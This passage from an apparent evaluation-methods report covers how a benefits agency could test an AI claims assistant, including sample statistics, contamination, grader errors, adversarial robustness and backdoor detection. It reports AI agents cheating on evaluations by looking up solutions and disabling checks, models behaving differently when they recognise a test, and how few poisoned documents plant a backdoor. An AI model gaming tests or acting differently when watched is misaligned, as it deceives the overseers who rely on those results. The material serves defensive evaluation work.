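| Officers notice bad drafts | A trial in which officers receive some drafts with planted errors | Officers take the same care in a trial as in a busy week | The officers knew that someone was watching |
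| The agency is using the version it tested | Records of the model version and settings | The vendor announces every change | The vendor controls the service and could change it unannounced |
| Claimants can get a wrong refusal reversed | Past appeal records | Claimants will recognise a wrong refusal | The refusal letter may repeat the assistant's omission |

The agency must then address each doubt. It could collect more evidence, perhaps by planting errors in officers' ordinary work with their prior consent. It could also narrow what it asserts about the system by sending claims under a new law to officers without a draft. If a doubt remains, the official who accepts the risk should see it in the document before signing.

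A common objection is that an assurance case invites one-sided argument, because its writers usually want to deploy the system and can nearly always find some favourable evidence. Kapusta and colleagues define an assurance case as an argument "demonstrating that an assurance claim (D-5) is true". This definition does little to prevent the problem because it does not mention contrary evidence. They also tell developers to repeat the second phase until stakeholders accept the case. Their assessments do include a search for hazards and gaps, but a team that keeps revising its argument until someone approves it may improve the writing without changing the assistant.

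The usual response is to require reviewers to look for defeating evidence, meaning facts that would show that a step in the argument is wrong. For the first row of the table, a reviewer might search appeals for drafts that misled an officer, or compare recent files with those in the test. The reviewer records every doubt, including unresolved ones, and how each was handled. Preregistration also helps. The agency writes and approves its test plan and a draft of the report before testing begins, so it cannot later choose whichever analysis looks best.

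This reply is convincing only if reviewers can examine the underlying evidence and reject the case. A reviewer who sees only the finished document can criticise its logic but will not know whether the authors left out an unfavourable test.

### How many files to test

Suppose the assistant makes a serious error on a proportion *p* of files. If testers choose *n* files independently and at random, the probability that they find no serious error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

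A test of 300 files without a serious error supports a claim that the serious error rate is below about 1 in 100, even though the observed rate is zero. To support a claim of under 1 in 1,000, the agency needs 2,995 files with no serious errors. If one file has a serious error, the agency needs about 4,740 files in total, because the calculation must then use the probability of finding one error or none.

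| Claimed error rate | Files needed with no serious error | Files needed with one serious error | Errors a year at the claimed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 2,000 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 200 |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 20 |

The 95 percent describes how reliable the test is. If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a random set of 2,995 files would pass about 5 percent of the time. A pass does not mean that the claim has a 95 percent chance of being true.

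An assistant that meets the agency's requirement can also fail the test. If its true error rate were 1 in 2,000, half the rate the agency allows, it would get through 2,995 files without a serious error only about 22 percent of the time. If the test used 4,740 files and allowed one error, it would pass about 32 percent of the time. An assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass the smaller test about 74 percent of the time. Evaluators call this calculation power analysis, and the International Network recommends using it to choose the number of test items.

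The agency must choose its plan before it sees any results. Suppose it tests 2,995 files, finds one error, and only then decides to continue to 4,740 and accept the assistant if no more appear. An assistant with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 percent to almost 8 percent.

If an officer can read 12 files a day in full, two independent readings of 2,995 files take about 500 officer-days, or roughly a working year for two people. Supporting a claim that the serious error rate is under 1 in 100 would take only about 50 officer-days, but there could still be nearly 2,000 serious errors a year. The agency may decide that the smaller test is enough for a trial in one office.

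### Related files and repeated runs

The calculation above assumes that one file's result gives no information about another's, which is often untrue of claim files. Ten claimants may have letters from the same clinic, all written on a confusing form, and if the assistant misreads one letter, it will probably misread the others.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 when results within a group are unrelated and 1 when all of them succeed or fail together. For groups of *m* files with correlation *r*, the effective sample is the number of files divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 3,000 files in groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so the files count as about 1,070 independent ones. A test without errors would then support a claim of about 2.8 in 1,000, which allows 560 serious errors a year instead of 200.

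To make up for this, the agency would need about 8,400 files in similar groups. A better option is to take one file from each of 2,995 clinics, if the agency deals with that many. It would then have to weight the results if some clinics send far more files than others. The agency also has to estimate the correlation from another source, such as a pilot, because a test with no failures cannot show whether failures occur together.

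Results from repeated runs on one file are even more closely related. Running each of 300 files ten times shows how much the assistant's answers vary, but the 3,000 results are not independent. If the correlation between runs on the same file is 0.8, they are equivalent to about 370 independent results.

The Princeton researchers still recommend repeated runs, because two systems with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. If a system always fails on the same files, the agency could identify them and send them straight to officers, but it is much harder to guard against a system that may fail on different files each time. In a study of 14 leading models, the researchers ran each task five times and found that overall reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They describe the findings as preliminary, and their limited set of benchmarks did not include benefit claims.

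NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises a February 2026 NIST report on the same statistical problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, usually scored automatically. NIST distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on those particular questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because testers could have drawn different questions. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

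The benefits agency needs generalized accuracy because its test files represent next year's 200,000 files. NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's capability. With data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower confidence intervals than simpler calculations. It requires more assumptions, which the agency would have to check before relying on the narrower intervals.

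### Rates too low to establish by testing

To show that the assistant recommends cutting off a dying claimant's benefits in fewer than 1 file in a million, the agency would need about 3 million files without such an error. That is 15 years of claims, during which the vendor would replace the model many times.

NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli described this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Aircraft software may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. Running many machines at once shortens the test, but not enough to make it practical.

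Butler and Finelli also examined combining several separately written programs. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, they should fail together only once in a million cases. They argued that experiments could not establish independence at such low failure rates. The benefits agency would have the same difficulty if it used a second language model to check the first, because both might misread the same faded pay record.

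In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied similar arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving fleet's fatality rate was no higher, its cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

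Engineers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that some software meets its specification. NIST says in an outline for a proposed testing standard that this is generally not achievable for large models, whose test results often show tendencies or likelihoods. The agency therefore needs a safeguard for dying claimants, such as a rule that sends their files directly to an officer, that does not depend on proving a very low error rate.

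### When the test differs from the work

The vendor will probably offer benchmark scores before the agency has tested any files. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which NIST published as a draft in January 2026, is aimed partly at organisations that deploy AI. It says benchmarks can be particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short, but cannot meet every objective. A good score on general reading comprehension might help the agency choose which models to try, but it is weak evidence that the assistant can tell when a medical letter is too old to support a claim.

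Even a test on the agency's own files can mislead if testers use whichever files are easiest to obtain. Files that officers have already scanned may be neater than those in storage, and closed cases may exclude the hardest claims, which are still under appeal. The agency should draw its test files at random from everything it received over a full year.

A random sample may contain too few unusual files. If 5 percent of files are handwritten, a test of 2,995 files will include about 150 handwritten ones. If the assistant makes no errors on those 150, the upper bound on its error rate for handwritten files is about 2 percent, or 20 times the rate in the agency's main claim. The agency would need to test more handwritten files separately before saying that the assistant works equally well for those claimants.

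The system in use may also differ from the one the agency tested. The International Network warns that nominally the same model can have materially different capabilities when run by different providers, perhaps because one has compressed it to save money. The network therefore advises evaluators to record the provider, model version and settings with the results. If the vendor replaces the model, the old results are still accurate for the old model, but the agency has to argue again that they are relevant to the system in use.

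### Test items the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when test material gets into a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer it was trained on without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. Adding more questions from the same source does not help if those were also in the training data.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST centre that became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, builds some private tests because models may have been trained on the questions in public ones. In one evaluation, CAISI compared models' scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, and PortBench, a private software test it had built. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on both, at 81 and 78 percent, but DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 74 percent on the public test to 44 percent on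 the private one. Training on the public questions could produce this pattern, but PortBench may also require skills that weaker models lack. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini fell even further, from 73 to 41 percent. The comparison is a good reason to distrust a public score on its own, but it does not prove that any particular model was trained on the questions.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation also relies on unseen data. Organisations can submit their own datasets and tasks and learn how leading models perform on them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme offers the benefits agency little for now. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build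 trust in private benchmarks.

If the agency tests the assistant by sending private claim files to the vendor, as OMB allows, the vendor then has the test, and the agency can no longer assume that no model has seen the files. The contract should forbid the vendor from training on the files or showing them to developers. If the agency cannot check that the vendor complied, it should use fresh files for the next test.

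Agency staff can also spoil a test without training a model. If they change the assistant's instructions until it does well on a particular set of 500 files, its score on those files no longer shows how well it will do on others. The International Network considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in evaluation. It suggests using a few files for initial exploration, 70 to 80 percent of the rest for adjusting the system, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for a final test that nobody examines beforehand. At those proportions, a final test of 2,995 files would require roughly 10,000 to 15,000 files in total. But the network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and an agency with plenty of files could adjust the system using only a few hundred.

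### Graders that make mistakes

Paying officers to read 2,995 files twice is expensive, so the agency may want to use another language model to grade the drafts. Suppose this grader catches only 60 percent of serious errors. If it finds none in 2,995 files, the upper bound on the rate of errors it can catch is 1 in 1,000. Dividing by 0.6 gives an upper bound of about 1 in 600 for all serious errors, which is too high to support the agency's claim.

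False alarms create extra work, but they weaken the inference less than missed errors do if officers check the flagged drafts. A grader that wrongly flags 1 percent of the 2,995 good drafts would flag about 30, which officers could read in a few days. Officers would not normally read the drafts that the grader passed, so they would not find the errors it missed.

The International Network advises evaluators to compare an automated grader with human judgments on a representative sample. That is sensible for common mistakes but not enough for rare ones. If 1 draft in 1,000 contains a serious error, a random sample of 200 will probably contain none, and the agency will learn almost nothing about how many serious errors the grader misses. The agency therefore also needs a set of drafts with known serious errors, including subtle omissions that resemble real ones.

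The answer key may be wrong. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, that made models look overconfident when they had solved a task correctly. When the researchers kept only the tasks with verified answers, almost all the scores for how well models predicted their own success improved. An agency that uses old decisions as its answer key has a similar problem, because some of those decisions were mistakes that nobody appealed.

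A model can also get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's records for cases of AI agents looking up solutions or exploiting weak scoring rules. On a cybersecurity test called Cybench, agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3 percent of the records. On SWE-bench Verified, they looked up newer versions of the code in at least 0.1 percent of records and disabled checks in at least 0.2 percent. On one of CAISI's internal tests, the cheating rate was 4.8 percent. Rates of 0.1 to 0.3 percent hardly affect a comparison between models that score 70 and 80 percent, but they would be large enough to invalidate the result for an agency trying to establish an error rate below 0.1 percent.

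Those were coding and cybersecurity tasks, so the rates may differ for benefit claims, but the same weakness could occur. If the agency tests the assistant on closed cases and lets it search agency records, the assistant may find the original decision letter and copy the outcome. Testers should remove such letters and read a sample of the assistant's search logs as well as its answers.

### Models that recognise a test

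A model may behave differently when something in its input suggests that it is being tested. The statistical argument depends on the assistant treating test files and ordinary files alike. If it is more careful with test files, a larger test will measure its error rate on those files more precisely but will still understate its error rate on ordinary files.

Some models state in their written reasoning that they appear to be in an evaluation. The International Network advises evaluators to report such statements and discuss how they may have affected the results. The absence of these statements is only weak reassurance, because a model may respond to signs of an evaluation without mentioning them. Researchers are still working out how to measure this effect when the model doesn't mention it, so the agency cannot subtract a known amount from the score to correct for it.

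It can at least remove obvious signs that a file is a test, such as claimants named "Test Person", identical filing dates and instructions that mention an evaluation. A better approach is to run the assistant on new claims as they arrive but withhold its drafts from the officers who decide them. Testers can then compare the drafts with an independent reading of each file. This way the assistant receives exactly the input it would receive in use, and no decision letter exists for it to copy.

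The agency receives 200,000 claims a year, or about 800 each working day, so it would have enough for the test within a week. It should still spread the sample over several months, because January claims may differ from summer claims.

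## Robustness: what current methods can show and what research must supply

A sample of claims collected over several months shows how the assistant handles the paperwork people usually send. The agency also needs to know how well the assistant will work when that paperwork changes, and when someone prepares a file to mislead it. Researchers call both abilities "robustness", but evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

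### Natural change and deliberate attack

Robustness to natural change is measured as an average across cases. The agency can take 300 files, rescan them at lower quality, and count how often the recommendation changes. If it never does, the 3/*n* rule supports a claim that such rescanning changes fewer than about 1 recommendation in 100. The agency has to guess which changes will occur, but nobody is choosing them to do harm.

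Suppose 1 in 1,000 small rewordings of a medical letter makes the assistant miss that the letter is out of date. Doctors who aren't trying to fool the assistant will trigger this error by chance in 0.1 percent of outdated letters. Someone who can test rewordings on the assistant, or on a copy of the same model, has a 95 percent chance of finding a harmful one within 3,000 attempts, and can then use it in every claim.

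According to *SABER*, a DARPA programme description, much work on robustness has dealt with natural drops in performance. Researchers have known since at least 2014 that an adversary who controls the input can manipulate an AI system, but they have usually tested such attacks in conditions far more controlled than those on a battlefield.

An attacker who could change anything could simply replace the whole file, so a claim about attacks has to limit what the attacker may do. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) does this with a set of allowed changes, *S*. A model is robust to attack if its error stays low under the worst change in that set. Developers can train for this by solving

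min over θ of the average, over training examples (*x*, *y*), of [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *x* for an input, *y* for the right answer, δ for the attacker's change and *L* for a measure of error. The inner maximisation finds the change that increases the error most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. In practice, this method, called adversarial training, alters each training image in small steps, each chosen to increase the error, and keeps the total change within *S*. It then updates the model on the altered image.

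Attack algorithms rarely find the worst case. If testers attack a model and succeed on 5 percent of images, the worst-case error on those images is at least 5 percent and may be much higher. The agency needs an upper bound on the error, but these attacks provide only a lower bound. Many published defences looked strong until other researchers designed attacks specifically for them. A vendor's statement that its model "resisted all attacks" is weak evidence unless the vendor also describes who attacked it, what they were allowed to change and how hard they tried.

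### Describing the attacker

In March 2025, NIST published a vocabulary for such descriptions in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), intended as a common language for later standards and practice guides. *Adversarial Machine Learning* classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also separates predictive AI, such as a fraud score, from generative AI, such as a language model (HSToday, *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*).

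For the claims assistant, the agency might describe its attackers like this:

| Attacker | What the attacker can change or see | Goal | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claimant or paid adviser | Letters and forms in the claimant's own file | Approval of a weak claim | Use |
| A stranger who publishes web pages | Documents that a developer may collect as training data | A hidden behaviour to exploit later | Training |
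| An employee of the vendor | The training data or the model itself | Any of these, or sabotage | Training or an update |
| Someone with a stolen officer's login | Questions to the assistant and its answers | Private information about claimants | Use |

The agency can enter each row in its assurance case as a reason for doubt. The first row deserves the most attention because every claimant already has the access it requires. The agency can use the taxonomy to identify attackers it has overlooked, but not as evidence that the assistant would withstand them.

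### A guarantee for small changes to an image

Certified robustness replaces the search for a successful attack with a proof that no allowed change to the input will alter the model's answer. One method, randomized smoothing, works with image classifiers of any design. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest guarantee the method can give without further assumptions about the classifier.

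Suppose the agency has a classifier that sorts scanned pages into pay records, medical letters and application forms. Smoothing works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the scan and add random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on every noisy copy.
3. Return the most common label, or return none if its lead over the next label is too small to be sure of.

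Let *pA* be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and *pB* the probability that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed classifier will then return the same label after any change to the scan smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, where black is 0 and white is 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives about 2.33 for 0.99 and about −2.33 for 0.01. If σ = 0.25, *pA* = 0.99 and *pB* = 0.01, then R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

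Altering the scan shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction. The proof considers the worst classifier that fits the observed probabilities, which has a straight boundary at right angles to that direction. If 99 percent of the copies are on the correct side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. The winning label keeps its majority until the centre crosses the boundary, which requires a shift of 0.58 when the standard deviation is 0.25 (2.33 × 0.25).

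An attacker with that allowance could change one pixel value by 148 brightness levels out of the usual 255, or 1,000 values by fewer than five levels each. People would probably not notice the second change.

Nobody can calculate *pA* exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used a cautious lower bound that left at most a 0.1 percent chance of issuing a false certificate. This limits the radius they can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, R cannot exceed about 0.95 when σ is 0.25. More noise allows a larger radius but hides detail that the classifier needs. Their results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, show how much accuracy this costs:

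| Size of change | Correct and certified at that size | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The 49 percent figure is based on only 500 ImageNet photographs for each classifier, so it has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute. The figures also predate work, described in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), that combined smoothing with adversarial training to certify larger radii. An agency that buys an image classifier should ask for that product's certified accuracy on the kind of images the agency uses.

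The certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier confidently mistakes a medical letter for a pay record, smoothing will certify the wrong label. Testers can count correct labels on a test set because they know the answers, but for a new scan the agency gets only a label and a radius.

The allowed set is also narrow, because Cohen and colleagues' guarantee covers only changes that are small in total. Anyone could print a sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes every colour value under it by 100 levels. By the formula for size, that would be a change of about 34, more than ten times the largest radius in the table. Researchers have developed smoothing methods for allowed sets of other shapes.

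Certified accuracy can already serve as evidence in an assurance case for claims about small pixel changes. The assumption that a real attacker would stay within the certified radius is weak, because a claimant who wants to deceive the page sorter can attach a different document more easily than adjust 1,000 pixels by five levels each.

### Why the guarantee is hard to extend to language

A small enough change to an image's pixel values almost never changes what the picture shows, so the right answer stays the same. Text has no comparable measure of how small a change is. Adding the single word "not" to "the patient can work" reverses its meaning, so the assistant's recommendation ought to change as well. If a doctor rewrote the whole letter without altering its meaning, the recommendation should stay the same, but a count of changed words would rate that rewrite as the larger attack.

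Ideally, the allowed set would contain every text that leaves the correct decision unchanged. Nobody can write that set down for medical letters, because that would require a complete rule for deciding claims. The set would also have to include letters with added instructions to the assistant, since a prompt injection doesn't change a claimant's eligibility. Such a letter may contain several new paragraphs, so a guarantee limited to small edits wouldn't cover it.

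A developer could choose a narrower set of changes, such as swaps from a fixed list of synonyms, and try to prove that no combination of swaps changes the recommendation. Even a sound proof would not cover changes outside the list, which attackers could still make. If a vendor describes a language model as "certified robust", the agency should ask which changes the certificate covers and check whether its likely attackers would make only those changes.

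The form of the output is also a problem, because smoothing takes a vote among labels. The assistant's three recommendations (approve, refuse or ask for evidence) could go to a vote, but its summaries are harder to count, since two summaries can differ in every sentence and still be equally good. Smoothing would also require a lot of computation: at 100,000 runs per file, certifying a year's 200,000 files would take 20 billion runs of the model. Fewer runs would take less computation but would certify less.

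### How few documents it takes to plant a backdoor

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the model before the agency buys it. A backdoor is a behaviour, usually introduced through training data, that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a claims assistant might recommend approval whenever a letter contained a particular odd phrase. The agency could test it on 2,995 ordinary files, find no serious errors and accept it, because no honest claimant would have used the phrase.

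Developers gather much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text to poison a model, which would make poisoning impractical against large models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

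The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They then scored how unpredictable each model's output was with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly garbled.

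The score rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack did not succeed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no noticeable protection. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. They taught the openly available model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the share of triggered requests that worked. The poisoned model refused harmful requests without the trigger and scored about as well as a clean one on standard benchmarks, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

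The study does not show that someone could backdoor a commercial assistant with 250 web pages. Developers put models through extensive further training before release, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive it. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn. Training a model to approve weak claims while still writing plausible summaries might take more documents. The largest model in the study was also small by current commercial standards.

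The study does undermine the common reassurance that poisoned text will be too small a share of the training data to matter. Checking a sample of the data helps little at this scale. If the 13-billion-parameter model's clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, its training set would contain about 155 million documents, and reviewers who sampled 1 percent would have to read about 1.5 million. They would probably come across only two or three of the 250 poisoned documents, and might not recognise them. But if the vendor fine-tunes the assistant on 5,000 of the agency's old claim files, the agency can have someone check every one.

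### What TrojAI found about detection

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began its TrojAI programme in 2020 to try to detect backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The programme assumed that an organisation had bought a model from someone else and could not inspect its training, which is also the benefits agency's position.

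The test design was unusually strict. In each round, the evaluators trained a new collection of models and put backdoors in roughly half. Research teams received some of these models to develop their detectors, which they submitted as sealed software packages. NIST ran the packages on machines with no network connection and tested them on models the teams had never seen, so the teams could not study the test models by hand or adjust their software during the test. Over the programme, the evaluators produced 19,264 models for tasks such as recognising images, answering questions and detecting malicious files.

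Two approaches emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast, but it works best on small models and needs similar models, some clean and some backdoored, for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to look for an input that sets off a hidden behaviour. It requires far more computing, but Reese and colleagues considered it arguably the most successful, especially as the models grew.

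The detectors often raised false alarms. A poorly trained model that keeps misclassifying one kind of image can look backdoored, and so can a clean model that is unusually sensitive to small changes. The researchers also found "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from data nobody has tampered with. A model might recognise cows partly by the grass behind them, for example. One clean model performed very differently on images of military facilities taken between 8 and 9 in the morning than on those taken at other times. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can use it like a planted trigger. If the claims assistant had learned to favour letters with a certain hospital's letterhead, a forger could exploit that even if nobody had intended it.

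Detectors also tended to fit the round they were built for. Changes to the settings the evaluators used to train the models, such as the learning rate, could affect the results considerably. Adapting a technique from images to language took substantial work. Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining detectors from one team, so an agency with access to several independent detectors should use more than one.

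The rounds most relevant to a federal buyer of a language model were also the smallest. By the programme's counts, large language models accounted for 194 of the 19,264 models, or 1 percent, and the largest of these had 9 billion parameters. In one round, four teams' detectors ranked every backdoored model above every clean one, but the test set contained only 12 models. If six had backdoors, a detector that misses 39 percent of backdoors would have about a 5 percent chance of catching all six.

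All the backdoors in that test set also worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and at worst was about as good as guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, a similar change had reduced the detectors' scores only slightly. Less reliable backdoors matter for benefit claims because a fraud ring that can file hundreds of claims doesn't need a trigger that works every time.

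Reese and colleagues concluded that large language models remain an unsolved problem. There are too many possible text inputs to search them all, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Repair is also uncertain. Teams tried rejecting suspicious inputs, cleaning them and retraining the model. Some methods greatly reduced a backdoor's effect, but none could guarantee its removal, and retraining usually reduces accuracy somewhat, even if the model had no backdoor.

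A clean result from a backdoor detector can support a modest claim about a small image classifier if the detector's developers tested it on similar models with known backdoors. For a large language model, the agency should record a clean result as weak evidence and list undetected backdoors as a remaining doubt. Many agencies will be unable to run such a detector because weight analysis requires the model's parameters, which a vendor that rents out its model may not share.

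### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's output by examining its internal calculations. If these methods worked reliably, the benefits agency could check whether the assistant's recommendation depended on the doctor's doubts about a diagnosis or on the hospital's letterhead. The assistant's written explanation cannot establish which, because the model generates it the same way as any other text.

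The TrojAI evaluators tested a simple technique, the linear probe, on language models with known backdoors. As a model reads a text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers. The evaluators recorded one list from each layer for many inputs. They averaged the lists from inputs where the backdoor was active, averaged those from the other inputs, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction, and the further a new input's list lies along it, the more likely the backdoor is to be active.

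The evaluators scored the probes by the chance that an active case would rank above an inactive one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The median score for the best layer was 0.993. To check that the probes were not just detecting the trigger's last word, they added that word to the clean examples in one version of the test, and the best scores hardly changed. Results depended more on how they planted the backdoor. The average score was 0.998 when the training examples put the planted response directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text.

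These are good results, but the evaluators already knew the triggers and used them to build the probes. The benefits agency would have no examples of an active backdoor to average. The experiment shows that the model contains information about a backdoor, but researchers still need a way to find it without knowing what to look for. Reese and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders, which are designed to break a model's internal numbers down into recognisable features, show potential but have difficulty isolating a backdoor without prior knowledge of it.

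People also have to understand what a tool finds. In a 2024 competition, researchers reconstructed the triggers hidden in an image model, and 100 survey participants tried to identify each one from eight options. When shown the images from the TrojAI evaluators' entry, 92 percent recognised a clownfish and 85 percent a fork, but only 3 percent recognised an apple and 5 percent a wood-grain pattern, compared with about 12.5 percent expected from guessing. This entry had the second-highest average recognition rate, so an agency should not expect its reviewers to interpret such images reliably.

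For now, interpretability is more useful for identifying possible problems than for confirming or ruling them out. If a probe suggests that the assistant responds strongly to letterheads, testers can swap the letterheads on 300 files and count how many recommendations change. The agency can run that experiment without access to the model's internals, and the count is much easier to defend in an assurance case than an interpretation of those internals.

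### What federal research should deliver

The White House made this research a priority in July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan*, which lists investment in "interpretability, control, and robustness breakthroughs" among its policies for speeding up innovation. The plan describes the inner workings of the most advanced systems as poorly understood, in a passage quoted by Insurance Journal (2025). According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the plan calls for a technology development programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), because unpredictable systems are hard to use where national security is at stake. But the plan recommends actions and does not order them, as the trade publication Breaking Defense pointed out. It gives agencies a reason to expect better methods, but does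 not yet provide evidence they can use in an assurance case.

Before the plan, DARPA had funded research on defences against deceptive inputs through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. An agency would have to test any such defence on its own system, using attacks designed to defeat that defence, before citing it as evidence.

DARPA's SABER program (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to find out how well attacks on AI work outside the laboratory. DARPA wants to build an exemplary red team with the tools and skills to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. It cautions that published demonstrations may not reflect real operations, because in most of them researchers had full control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings. In the field, a drone's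 camera may see an adversarial pattern from the wrong angle or in poor light. Attacks may therefore be harder there than in published experiments, but DARPA says that the operational risks remain largely unknown, so a system cannot be assumed to be safe.

A SABER test of a particular vehicle could provide direct evidence about that vehicle, as long as its software and surroundings stayed similar. The benefits agency will gain less. DARPA's SABER *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) excludes language models and says the programme will focus on discriminative AI, meaning systems that classify or detect things. It adds that some experience of attacking language models might carry over to SABER. Some of SABER's methods may in turn be useful to civilian agencies, but its success rates will not apply to a claims assistant.

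The programme closest to the agency's needs is DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ), which aims to predict mathematically when a generative model will show a capability and when it will not. Current evaluations resemble quizzes for people, and DARPA sees no reason to believe that a model will give the same answers if the questions are reworded even in simple ways. *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a funding notice from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, describes one group of AIQ researchers developing theory and another building ways to test it at scale. The software company Kitware leads the programme's testing and evaluation with a toolkit called MAGNET, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*. DARPA also plans to work with NIST, which could help civilian agencies use the results.

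AIQ is still at an early stage. Patrick Shafto presented its first year of progress at a machine-learning conference in 2026. In that talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, he wrote that evaluators still have "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". AIQ is meant to solve this problem, so his statement is a reason to distrust any vendor that already offers such a guarantee for a language model.

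An AIQ result would be useful to the benefits agency if it supported a statement such as "the assistant makes a serious error on fewer than 1 file in 1,000, provided that no file exceeds 80 pages and at most 10 percent are handwritten". The agency could check those conditions every week and stop relying on the guarantee when they no longer held. A guarantee that required next year's files to come from the same statistical distribution as the test files would rest on the same assumption the agency already has to make when it tests 2,995 files. Researchers would also have to show that the guarantee held for models and tasks they had not used to develop the theory, and that the agency could apply it to a rented model whose parameters it cannot see.

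## Running a red team

No current method can guarantee that a language model will withstand an attack, so the benefits agency has to test its claims assistant by attacking it. "Red teaming" covers several activities, so a vendor can truthfully say that it has red-teamed its model without having tested anything the agency needs tested.

### Four activities with one name

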